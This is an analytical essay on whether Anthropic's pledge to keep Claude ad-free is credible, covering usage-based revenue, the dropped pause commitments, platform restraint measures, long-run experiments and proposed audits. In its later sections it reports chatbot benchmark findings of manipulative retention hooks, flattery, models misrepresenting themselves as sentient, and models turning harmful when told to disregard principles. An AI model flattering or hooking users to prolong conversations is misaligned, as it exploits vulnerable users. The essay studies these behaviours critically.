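In February, Anthropic said its income came from enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions. Figures from its later filing to go public show that most of this income depends on how much customers use Claude. In the first nine months of 2026, customers paid $26.3 billion in usage-based charges, or 79% of revenue, and $6.9 billion for subscriptions, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra.

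About 11,900 large customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September and together provided 74% of revenue. Around 40 million smaller customers provided the other 26%, an average of about $230 each.

Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900% (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), which means that a group of existing customers was spending about nine times as much as it had a year earlier. Investors watching that figure will want customers to use Claude more.

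Under usage pricing, Anthropic charges by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Sacra lists the price of Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. Long conversations are especially expensive because the model reprocesses the whole conversation each time it replies. Suppose each of a user's messages is 100 tokens and each reply is 400.

| | 10 exchanges | 20 exchanges |
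|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 23,500 | 97,000 |
| Tokens written | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Price of the conversation | $0.17 | $0.55 |
| Conversations that $20 would buy | 115 | 36 |

Doubling the length of the conversation roughly triples its price, although Anthropic's discount for text the model has already processed would make the increase smaller. A business paying by the token would pay Anthropic the extra 38 cents, but a user on the $20-a-month Pro plan would pay nothing more, and Anthropic would cover the cost of the extra computing, which is presumably lower than its list price.

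That changes when subscribers reach their usage limit. They can then pay for extra use or move to a Max plan at $100 or $200 a month, at least five times the price of Pro, so heavy use can bring Anthropic more revenue as well as higher costs. Even then, Anthropic doesn't gain from every additional hour of use. In February the largest plan allowed up to 20 times as much use as Pro, according to PPC Land. At $200, a customer who used all of it would pay half as much per unit of use as a Pro subscriber who used their full allowance. Financially, the ideal subscriber buys a high limit and uses little of it.

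| Customer | What more use means for Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Free user | A cost, unless the user later subscribes |
| Subscriber well below the limit | A cost, though a regular habit makes renewal more likely |
| Subscriber who keeps reaching the limit | A chance to sell an upgrade or extra use |
| Business paying by the token | More revenue straight away |

Subscriptions and business contracts remove Anthropic's incentive to keep free users talking for as long as possible, but the company still has an incentive to increase use of Claude in general.

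### Does billed use count as engagement?

Much of the AI work that businesses pay for doesn't require anyone's attention. Sacra describes a search of biological data in September 2026 in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens over 21 hours. At Opus 5.5's prices, a customer would pay at most $4,200 for that many tokens, which is what 210 Pro subscribers pay in a month. A developer with customers like these can grow quickly without making its chatbot more engaging.

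Business customers also object when their use rises without results. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that companies were realizing how much they spent on Claude, and that spending cuts could weaken Anthropic's revenue. The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, and 40% of respondents reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%.

Anthropic has responded to this pressure by making work cheaper. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A company trying to run up its customers' bills would be unlikely to promote such a cut. Anthropic may still expect to earn more in total, since customers who pay 40% less per task need to run only 67% more tasks to spend the same amount.

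The defence is weaker when a business uses Claude to run a chatbot for the public. The business sees the bill, but it may be glad to pay for longer conversations if it sells ads or subscriptions. Anthropic would then earn money from every additional message without showing an ad or training Claude to prolong the conversation. Neither the February pledge nor the revenue figures show how much of Anthropic's business comes from such customers.

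Anthropic's employees may also have idealistic reasons to want people to use Claude more. In the constitution, Anthropic argues that commercial success pays for its research and gives it more influence over government policy and industry norms. Someone who believed this could push for growth with a clear conscience.

### The campaign against OpenAI

Sceptics can point out that Anthropic's announcement was also marketing. Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) described the written pledge as the serious side of the company's position and its Super Bowl commercial as the pitch to consumers. According to PPC Land, Anthropic made four commercials and expected the two it ran around the game to reach about 120 million viewers. In one, a man doing pull-ups asks an AI how to get a six-pack. The AI gives him some sensible advice, then promotes insoles that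 make short men look taller.

Sam Altman said he had laughed, but called the campaign "clearly dishonest" because OpenAI's principles prohibit ads like the one it depicted. His objection has merit, since the commercial showed an advertiser taking over the answer. Anthropic's written argument about ads kept separate from answers is fairer to OpenAI and harder to rebut.

Altman also accused Anthropic of selling "an expensive product to rich people" and said that more Texans used ChatGPT for free than Americans used Claude in total. Anthropic replies that it offers a free version, gives nonprofits a large discount and may introduce cheaper plans. It accepts that doing without ads has drawbacks and that other companies might reasonably decide differently. For someone who can't afford a subscription, a chatbot with ads may well be better than an ad-free one with stricter limits.

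The campaign nonetheless makes the pledge more believable. Anthropic told 120 million people "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", so it would be embarrassed if it later sold ads, and OpenAI would have good reason to replay the commercial. That embarrassment would be a penalty for breaking the pledge, somewhat like the bet made by Schelling's house buyer, although nobody can say in advance how large the penalty would be. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, praised Anthropic for its honesty about the perverse incentives advertising can create.

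### How much revenue the pledge gives up

So far, Anthropic has probably given up very little revenue by keeping Claude free of ads. eMarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT. OpenAI's ad revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion in August. If Claude's audience is 18% as large as ChatGPT's and ads would earn the same amount per user, Anthropic would earn about $180 million a year from them. This is less than 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year.

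The estimate is rough, since Claude's share of users may differ outside the United States and its users may be worth more to advertisers. But even if the estimate is ten times too low, Anthropic would be giving up less than 3% of its revenue, so the pledge is weak evidence of Anthropic's priorities.

The cost could become much larger. Meta's advertising revenue is more than 200 times what ChatGPT's was in August. If ads in ChatGPT ever earned as much as Meta's do now, the same calculation would put Anthropic's forgone revenue at more than $36 billion a year, over half of what it currently earns. Anthropic would then face the problem that Kydland and Prescott described, because it made the promise when keeping it cost little.

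### The pause commitments that Anthropic dropped

Critics have a more serious reason to doubt Anthropic's promises. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, the company had said it would pause development of more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, the same month as the pledge on ads.

Anthropic's reason was that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. The company would also lose some of its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. This is a serious argument, but any company in a race could use it. Anthropic still takes a similar position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would let evaluators work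 inside the company but would slow frontier development only if the whole industry did. He also reported Anthropic's claim that it would lose to its rivals without AI that helps improve itself.

The argument does not fully apply to ads. Pausing development hurts Anthropic more when its rivals continue, but rivals' ads make an ad-free chatbot more unusual and therefore easier to sell to people who dislike ads. Anthropic can gain from staying ad-free even if no rival does, whereas it was much harder to gain from pausing alone.

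Competition could still give Anthropic a reason to change course. OpenAI might use its advertising revenue to give free users much better models or to undercut Anthropic's subscriptions, a possibility PPC Land raised in February. Anthropic could then argue that it needed ads to stay competitive, and that staying competitive was good for safety. This would resemble its argument against pausing alone.

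The episode is more useful as evidence of who controls Anthropic's promises. The company wrote the pause commitments, decided what they required and then removed them, even though they were much closer to its founding purpose than a policy on ads is. Nobody outside the company could make it keep them. Anthropic publicly explained why it removed them, but an explanation is all it has promised if it changes its mind about advertising.

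### The pledge in late 2026

The pledge was still on Anthropic's website in October 2026. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), the company's October 26 filing never mentions advertising and describes no version of Claude with ads or sponsored answers. The filing therefore gave investors no reason to expect ads, but Anthropic did not say there that it would never sell any.

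Anthropic's founders and a trust control most of the shareholder votes, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so new shareholders can't vote for ads on their own. But the company is under considerable financial pressure. Rijo reports that it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, and had signed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. The loss is less alarming than it looks, since Anthropic attributed it mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing and $2 billion of charges for matching donations. Ads at ChatGPT's current rates would do little to help, because $180 million would cover only about a quarter of one percent of the $69.8 billion in payments due within a year of September 2026.

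For now, Anthropic has a better way than advertising to earn more from consumers. In September it began merging its chatbot with Claude Cowork, an agent that works with a person's files and applications, starting with Pro and Max subscribers. Users can now "move from a simple question to complex, multi-step tasks" in one conversation, according to the filing quoted by Rijo. This may be very useful, but long tasks use up a subscriber's allowance faster than questions.

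Anthropic can also change the allowance. Rijo lists changes to usage limits among the risks to customers described in the filing. If the company lowered the limit on the Pro plan, light users would notice little, while heavy users would have to wait, pay for extra use or upgrade. This could let Anthropic earn more from the people most attached to Claude without showing them ads.

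## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares 18 attempts to limit use, discourage it or give up a reason for increasing it. "Only the firm" means nobody outside the company could force it to keep the measure.

| Who acted, and how | Pressure | Measured effect on usage | Who could enforce it | How long it lasted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook showed fewer viral videos, 2017 | Worry about passive viewing | About 5% less time | Only the firm | Unclear | Video time growing strongly by 2025 |
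| Facebook stopped rewarding comments and shares on some topics, from 2020 | Staff research on harmful posts | Unknown | Only the firm | Over four years | Still in place in January 2025 |
| Facebook favoured better news sources, 2020 | Staff alarm over false election claims | Unknown | Only the firm | Weeks | Withdrawn |
| Facebook cut political content, 2021 | Users tired of political fighting | Unknown | Only the firm | Up to four years | Weakened |
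| Instagram tested hidden like counts, 2019 | Concern for young users | Small, according to Instagram | Only the firm | Two years of tests | Weakened to an option |
| Instagram offered a 10-minute daily limit, 2018 | Unclear | Unknown | Only the firm | About three years | Weakened to 30 minutes |
| TikTok prompted teenagers after an hour, 2023 | Public concern about children | 1.4% less time, according to a lawsuit | Only the firm | Still in place in 2026 | Kept |
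| TikTok ended rewards for watching in the EU, 2024 | European Commission proceedings | Unknown | European Commission | No end date | No known breach |
| Meta accepted daily limits for teenagers, 2026 | A trial brought by states | Unknown | Court and states | Five years agreed | Not yet fully in force |
| Norsk Tipping capped losses, 2016 | Government mandate | Unknown, but revenue fell | Ministry and regulator | At least eight years | Kept, with stricter caps added |
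| China limited minors' gaming, 2019 | Law | No fall found in heavy play at all ages | Government | Since 2019 | Tightened |
| South Korea banned night-time gaming for children, 2011 | Law | No fall found, on weak evidence | Government | Ten years | Withdrawn |
| Replika removed erotic role-play, 2023 | Unclear | Unknown | Only the firm | Unclear | Withdrawn for existing users |
| Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, 2025 | Families' lawsuits | Unknown | Only the firm at first | No known reversal | Firm now bankrupt |
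| OpenAI withdrew a flattering update, April 2025 | Users' complaints | Unknown | Only the firm | No known reversal | Kept |
| OpenAI cut off GPT-4o, August 2025 | Concern about users' mental health | Unknown | Only the firm | Briefly | Reversed, then completed in 2026 |
| OpenAI pledged not to optimize for time spent, 2026 | Launch of ads | Unknown | Only the firm | Since January 2026 | No known breach |
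| Anthropic pledged to keep Claude free of ads, 2026 | Rivalry with OpenAI | Unknown | Only the firm | Since February 2026 | Kept so far |

Only two rows give a percentage change in usage, and one of those figures comes from a lawsuit. With so little data, it is easier to use the cases to rule out simple explanations than to confirm one.

### Why some measures lasted

TikTok's prompt and Facebook's cut in viral videos fit the idea that firms might keep measures that barely reduce usage and drop the rest. Norsk Tipping's loss cap does not fit, because the company gave up nearly NOK 150 million in a year, kept the cap and then added stricter ones. Character.AI's ban removed a whole kind of use, and no reversal is publicly known.

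Hidden like counts are hard to explain in the same way, because Instagram chose a weak version even though it said the effect on use was small. The benefit was small too. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites an internal study in which hiding likes reduced negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general well-being. A firm may therefore drop a feature that has little effect on use because the feature does little good.

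Outside enforcement better explains why an expensive measure can survive. Norsk Tipping's cap is the only measure in the table that had a large documented cost and has lasted a long time, and a ministry and a regulator backed it. Meta accepted daily limits during a trial. Bansal and Hendrix quote James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, who called the settlement "proof that the prospect of paying real money works".

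For more than four years, Facebook did not reward comments and shares on some topics, although nobody outside the company enforced this. South Korea's ban was law, but the government later repealed it. China's rule has lasted and even become stricter, without a measurable fall in heavy play.

Competition can push firms to abandon restraint, but it does not account for all of these cases. Meta cited its rivals when it settled, and OpenAI cited its own when it set its target for daily users. Yet no rival is known to have forced Facebook to give its news-quality scores less weight. OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o only two months after its "code red", when it had strong reason to keep users. Anthropic's rivalry with OpenAI gives it a reason to keep its promise about ads. Germany's shared limit on gambling deposits works among dozens of competing companies because it binds them all.

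Firms might also keep measures they expect to pay off in the long run. Facebook hoped that showing less politics would make usage grow again, and let some political content back in when it didn't. OpenAI could expect a chatbot that praised every idea to damage its reputation. Norsk Tipping's case counts against this explanation, since the company expected to lose money and did. Facebook's cut in viral videos also counts against it, since Zuckerberg had called time with friends more profitable, yet video time grew again.

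It is also hard to test whether managers expected a measure to be profitable, because outsiders rarely know what they were thinking. Once a measure has lasted, someone can nearly always find a way it might have been profitable.

### Less use now, more use later

If restraint makes users more loyal, a firm can keep its promise and make money. The best evidence comes from experiments that ran much longer than usual.

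Facebook tested a filter that let through only the notifications it considered relevant. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that the experiment ran for more than a year. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. They don't give the number of users or the size of either change.

Cunningham and colleagues describe similar reversals. They drew on public evidence and a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. In one experiment, Facebook removed some of its filters for low-quality posts, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than users with the filters. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy", watch time fell by 0.5% within three weeks, but after three months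 it was higher than among users whose recommendations had not changed.

Other changes reduced use and kept it down. Several platforms have tested chronological feeds, which mostly show the newest posts first instead of the posts most likely to get a reaction.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer notifications on Facebook | Less time | More time after a year |
| Fewer quality filters on Facebook | 0.4% more posts seen after a month | Less activity after two years |
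| Fewer "trashy" videos on YouTube | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time after three months |
| Largely chronological Facebook feed, 2018 | 3% less time after ten days | Still falling when the test ended |
| Largely chronological feeds, 2020 | 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram, averaged over three months | Unknown |
| Chronological Twitter feed, from 2016 | Unknown | About 38% fewer posts seen per day, according to a 2022 paper |

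The successful changes removed things many users disliked, while a chronological feed also removes posts they would have enjoyed. A chronological feed isn't clearly better for users either. In the 2020 experiment, it raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

People who work on these experiments think reversals are rare. Sigerson and colleagues gathered 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom agreed that short and long tests usually point the same way. They thought the published literature overstated how common reversals are because surprising results are more interesting. In 95% of 200 Netflix tests, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months. But two months would not have been long enough to see the benefit of Facebook's change to notifications.

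More loyal users aren't necessarily better off. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 survey of 100,000 people about Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" ranking. The survey found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. This is only weak evidence that the change did no good, since ranking changes rarely have a detectable effect on such broad measures.

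A feature meant to reduce use can also increase it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a Chinese short-video platform that tried to get users to go to bed. For about a week in 2022, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform showed randomly chosen users videos in which celebrities told viewers to sleep. The paper compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others and found that late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

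Luo and colleagues think the recommendation system learned from the campaign that some users liked celebrities, and then showed them more celebrity videos. A company could honestly call such a campaign a welfare feature even though the campaign kept people up later.

### Pandora's 21 months of advertising

The internet radio service Pandora tested a different sacrifice, giving up advertising revenue now to keep more listeners later. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with almost 35 million listeners that ran from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora randomly assigned listeners to nine groups, one for each combination of three, four or six ad breaks an hour and an average of one, one and a half or two ads per break. A larger control group kept the usual schedule.

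In the final month, the group with the most ads listened for 2.9% fewer hours than the control group, while the group with the fewest listened for 1.8% more. The effect took 12 to 15 months to settle. Early in the experiment, 1% more ads reduced listening by about 0.02%, but by the end the reduction was 0.07%. A test lasting a month or two could have underestimated the lost listening by a factor of three. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, in which the effect on listening again took over a year to settle.

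About 82% of the lost listening came from people returning on fewer days or not at all, and 18% from people listening less on the days they came. A company that measured only session length would have missed most of the loss.

Even so, the experiment is bad news for anyone who hopes that restraint will pay for itself. Listeners in the lightest group heard about 25% fewer ads per hour than the control group. Multiplying that by their extra listening gives a rough estimate of the total number of ads they heard:

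0.754 × 1.018 ≈ 0.77

Pandora would therefore have played about 23% fewer ads in return for 1.8% more listening. The same calculation for the group that heard the most ads gives about 34% more ads. The price of an ad might fall if Pandora sold more of them, which would reduce the gain. But more ads also led more people to buy the ad-free subscription. Long experiments can reveal that pushing users too hard makes them use a product less, without showing that the company loses more money than it gains.

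### The evidence from chatbots

No comparable year-long experiment appears to be public for ChatGPT, Claude or another general chatbot. The closest recent evidence is a three-week test of a new model for Ash, the mental-health chatbot, with about 6,700 users in each group. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* reports that the share of users who came back after seven days rose by 2.6 percentage points, while sessions became 19% shorter and active minutes did not change.

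This supports the idea that a chatbot can keep its users without longer conversations. But the developers trained the model on a mix of 26 signals that included return visits, and they weren't trying to reduce engagement. Three weeks is also too short to show lasting loyalty.

Their tests with simulated users also show why retention can be misleading. In one test, a scoring model picked the best of four candidate replies each time, without retraining the chatbot. Picking only for users' agreement produced 95% of the retention gain predicted for the full mix. A firm could therefore bring people back almost as effectively with something close to flattery. Another mix had the highest predicted retention, but it made simulated users write shorter messages and reveal less about their distress. The developers chose to deploy a different one. This looks like a small act of restraint, although the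 predictions are too rough to tell how much retention they gave up.

Chai's experiments also suggested that the longest conversations don't produce the most loyal users. Evidence from Character.AI is less encouraging. *Living with AI Companions (2026)* found that users who interacted more intensively at the start had about twice the odds of still using the service later, though they may have been more enthusiastic to begin with.

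Pandora's experiment is a reason to be careful with such correlations. When Goli and colleagues did not use the random assignment, they overestimated the effect of ads on listening time by a factor of about 1.7 to 5.5, even with more elaborate statistical methods.

### Where a promise is needed

A company doesn't need a binding promise to do what is already profitable. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that a new system significantly reduced daily notifications while increasing the share that people clicked. That share can rise even when use falls. If a user clicks two of ten notifications and the app drops four that the user would almost never have clicked, the click rate rises to nearly a third, even if total clicks dip slightly.

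An earlier Instagram project shows how a firm can look for forms of restraint that don't reduce use of its app. Meta (2022) wanted to send fewer notifications to active users who would have seen the same stories anyway. The difficulty was avoiding users who were active because of the notifications, since they might use the app less if they received fewer. Fewer notifications would presumably make the most difference to those users.

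A promise matters more when restraint is never profitable, as with Pandora's lighter advertising, or becomes profitable only after the managers responsible have been evaluated. According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies typically decide whether to launch a change after a test of one or two weeks, and measure teams against goals over six to 12 months. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, a ranking change can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect grows at a steadily slowing rate, a two-week test would show only about 29% of the eventual effect.

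Suppose a change cuts use by 1% at first, but the effect then improves steadily, reaching zero after nine months and a 1% gain after 18.

| When the firm looks | Effect at that point | Average effect since launch |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | −1% | −1% |
| 6 months | −0.33% | −0.67% |
| 12 months | +0.33% | −0.33% |
| 18 months | +1% | 0% |

A manager judged on average use over the first year would have reason to cancel this change, even though the company would gain by keeping it. A binding promise could then help the company by preventing managers from giving up too early. If restraint never pays, the promise has to bind the company against its financial interest for as long as the promise lasts.

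### What the record leaves out

The public knows most about the companies that were sued or whose employees leaked documents. Much of what Cunningham and colleagues report about Facebook comes from leaked files, and the figures on hidden like counts come from a lawsuit. A firm that quietly removed a harmful notification ten years ago and never brought it back would leave little public evidence of having done so.

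Companies also publish results that make them look good. Meta announced that sending fewer notifications had increased both satisfaction and use. Researchers who work with a company may have to accept conditions. Goli and colleagues, for example, agreed with Pandora's management not to discuss the policy implications of their results for the company. The long experiments are a selective sample too, because teams usually end a test early when its effect is very large in either direction.

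Firms or governments withdrew, weakened or temporarily reversed at least seven of the 18 measures in the table, or 39%. The failure rate for welfare features in general could be quite different. Large platforms each run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, so the public cases are a tiny and unrepresentative selection. If there were 100 unreported successes, the share would fall to about 6%. If there were also many features that firms rejected before launch, as Facebook did with its stronger filter for objectionable posts, the share would rise again.

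The cases are not independent either, since Meta accounts for seven of the 18. They also differ in age. The promises by OpenAI and Anthropic have lasted less than a year, while Facebook's restraint on viral videos has had eight years to fade. Outsiders have seen many internal documents from Meta but very few from Anthropic, which may make Anthropic look more reliable than it would if its files were public.

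## What outsiders would need to see

Usage figures alone would not show whether a developer had kept a promise about engagement, even if the company published all of them.

### Why a long conversation proves little

A conversation may be long because the task is hard, because the first answer was wrong, or because the chatbot ended every reply with a tempting question. Message counts also change for reasons unrelated to what the chatbot writes. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analysed about 324,000 conversations on compar:IA, a site where visitors compare AI models. On average, 23% of visitors asked a second question, and fewer did when the first answer came slowly. A developer that bought faster computers could therefore lengthen conversations without changing the model.

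Researchers disagree about which replies are a problem. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbots' social behaviour, defines an engagement hook as any tactic that extends a conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), which examined how GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika respond to vulnerable people, criticizes these chatbots for not continuing to ask follow-up questions, because such questions can help people think through a problem instead of brooding on it. A question like "What happened after your sister left?" could be a hook or good care, depending on who is asked and why.

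A developer can also prolong conversations without meaning to. Huang and colleagues point out that people tend to approve of flattery and claims of special understanding, so if a developer rewards replies that users rate highly, training makes both more common. If people then stay longer, the model has learned to prolong conversations even though nobody chose longer conversations as a goal. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* reports that conversations tended to continue longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, though this is only a correlation. OpenAI's withdrawn HH update fits this pattern, since it relied too heavily on exchanges that users liked and struck staff as too eager to keep talking.

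### The OpenAI and MIT study of heavy users

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until it began working with the MIT Media Lab in 2024. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey with 4,076 responses and an automated analysis of more than three million conversations for signs such as loneliness, requests for support and pet names. The researchers compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of that mode on at least one day.

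The team closely examined the conversations of roughly 6,000 power users. Most of these users rarely or never showed most of these signs, but a small number showed some of them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would have hidden this group.

The team also ran a 28-day trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, less sociable, more emotionally dependent on it and more compulsive in their use of it, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier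 scores on the same questionnaires.

Participants decided for themselves how long to talk, so these results don't show that longer use caused the harm. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might feel lonelier and also chat more, and adjusting for earlier scores cannot correct for that. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, was responsible. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so the trial is weak evidence about people who talk to ChatGPT for hours.

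The researchers did randomly assign people to text or to one of two voices, which used different written instructions. People spent 11% more time with the engaging voice than with the other (6.16 minutes a day against 5.56), and text users spent only 4.35 minutes. However, among people with the same amount of use, both voice groups reported less loneliness and less dependence than the text group. This advantage faded among heavier users. The comparison is not fully randomized either, because the voices changed how long people talked. Still, a design that lengthens conversations doesn't necessarily leave people worse off, at least over four weeks.

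OpenAI could study cause and effect more directly. It could give a random group of consenting users a version that winds down long conversations, then survey them and a comparison group several months later.

### What a developer could disclose

Engagement can influence training, the choice of which version to release, the interface, or staff targets. Each leaves records that a developer could publish or show to an auditor. The last row of the table covers the result of all these decisions.

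| Disclosure | What it would reveal | How a firm could game it |
|---|---|---|
| All reward signals used in training | Whether the model learns from length, return visits or user approval | Call a prediction of continued use "satisfaction" |
| Measures that decide a release, with their weights | Whether use counts when the firm chooses between versions | Give use a small weight that still decides close contests |
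| A/B tests in which a less engaging version won | Whether the firm ever gives up use for quality | Test a version it never meant to release, then reject it |
| Rules for notifications and suggested prompts | Whether the app pursues people who are using it less | Put the invitation to return inside the chatbot's replies |
| Staff targets and bonuses | What managers gain when use rises | Drop the written target but promote the same people |
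| The distribution of use, including the heaviest users | Whether growth comes from a small group | Leave out voice chats, or count one person's accounts separately |

A developer could not fool an auditor by renaming a reward signal if the auditor could run it. The auditor could apply the signal to several thousand stored conversations and check whether it favours replies that led to longer conversations. Comparing conversations about similar tasks would reduce the risk of mistaking a conversation that was long because the task was hard for one the AI had prolonged to keep the user engaged. The check would also catch a signal based on approval that had come to reward length by accident.

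Published weights can mislead even if they are accurate. Suppose a firm scores two versions out of 100, with 90% of the weight on quality and 10% on return visits.

| Version | Quality | Return visits | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 50 | 77.9 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 79.0 |

Version B is slightly worse on quality but wins because the two versions differ much more in return visits. Someone who saw only the weight given to each measure would conclude that return visits hardly mattered. Outsiders therefore also need to see the scores of the rejected versions.

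The most informative tests are those in which quality and engagement favored different versions. If people used the best version most, releasing it doesn't show whether the company put quality or engagement first. Suppose a developer made 40 release decisions in a year and the two measures conflicted in 12. A developer that ignored engagement would have chosen the better version all 12 times. If it chose the more engaging one nine times, it would need to explain why. OpenAI could use such a record to show whether it has ever kept its promise to block a launch because of testers' doubts.

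The distribution of use matters because the average can stay the same while a few people's use changes dramatically. If 99 people use a chatbot for ten minutes a day and one uses it for five hours, the average is 12.9 minutes. If the 99 cut back to seven minutes and the one doubles to ten hours, the average is still 12.9 minutes. A developer could publish the time spent by the median user, the top 1% and the top 0.1%, and the number of people who exceed four hours a day. It would need to separate work from personal conversation, since a programmer who uses a chatbot all day is in a different position from someone who can't stop talking to it.

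### Tests of chatbots' replies

De Freitas and colleagues tested how companion apps reply to a goodbye, and other researchers have tested general chatbots for a wider range of behaviour. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) put 660 prompts to each of 14 chatbot models. The prompts, some written by hand and others generated by AI models, were meant to provoke six kinds of manipulative or harmful behaviour, including "user retention". Three AI models judged the replies, and human experts reviewed the judgements.

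The judges found user retention in 77% of replies to the relevant prompts, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Meta's Llama 3 70B. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't describe today's chatbots. Kran and colleagues counted attempts to befriend the user as user retention, especially when the chatbot misrepresented what it is. They did not measure whether users stayed longer.

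HumaneBench, released in late 2025 by the public benefit corporation Building Humane Technology, tested 15 models on 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. It judged the replies by eight principles, including respect for users' attention, according to Rumage's *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (2025). Each model answered under its normal settings, then with instructions to follow the principles, and then with instructions to disregard them. Scores ranged from −1 to 1, according to ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails*.

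All 15 models behaved acceptably on most criteria under normal settings, but ten became harmful when told to disregard the principles. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to behave acceptably. Even under normal settings, models did poorly on respect for attention, encouraging people to keep chatting after hours of conversation, ForkLog reports. Companies can give their chatbots instructions that users never see, so a model that scores well in a test may behave differently inside a product.

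Two newer tests cover models from 2026. In one, Huang and colleagues collected 969 opening messages, taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations, and checked 26 models' replies against nine rules, including the one against engagement hooks. Grok 4.7 broke the rules in 13.8% of checks, GPT-6 Astra in 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6%. These rates also cover other faults, such as flattery and failing to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, so they don't measure engagement hooks alone. But they suggest that Anthropic's published instructions for Claude have not put it ahead of its rivals on this kind of behaviour.

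A developer could train a model to do well on a public test, so Huang and colleagues kept 229 longer conversations secret. The newest models ranked in the same order on those as on the public test.

The other test comes from a group led by the MIT Media Lab. *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports results for ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. In emotional conversations, the models avoided soliciting continued engagement only 1.7% of the time. That figure probably represents one conversation out of only 60, because the researchers tried each behaviour in six scenarios per model. They also designed the simulated users to put pressure on the models, and MIT Media Lab cautions that its scores don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

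None of these tests can show how a company made its decisions. A developer could do well on all of them and still release whichever version people used longest. The tests also miss notifications, bonuses and most changes that depend on a user's history. A bad score also doesn't prove that a company wanted its chatbot to behave that way. The tests are still worth running, because a hook can harm someone even if nobody intended it.

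### What Europe's audits have achieved

To check the promise itself, someone has to examine the company's records. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) allows auditors to ask for data, interview staff, use test environments and see documents about internal decisions. Companies must publish the report three months after the audit is completed, according to EUR-Lex. An auditor with similar access to an AI developer could find out why the developer released a particular model.

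But the platforms choose and pay their auditors, who base their criteria on benchmarks the platforms supply. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, warned that auditors might cater to clients to keep lucrative contracts. An AI developer with the same freedom could define "optimizing for time spent" so narrowly that it would almost always pass an audit.

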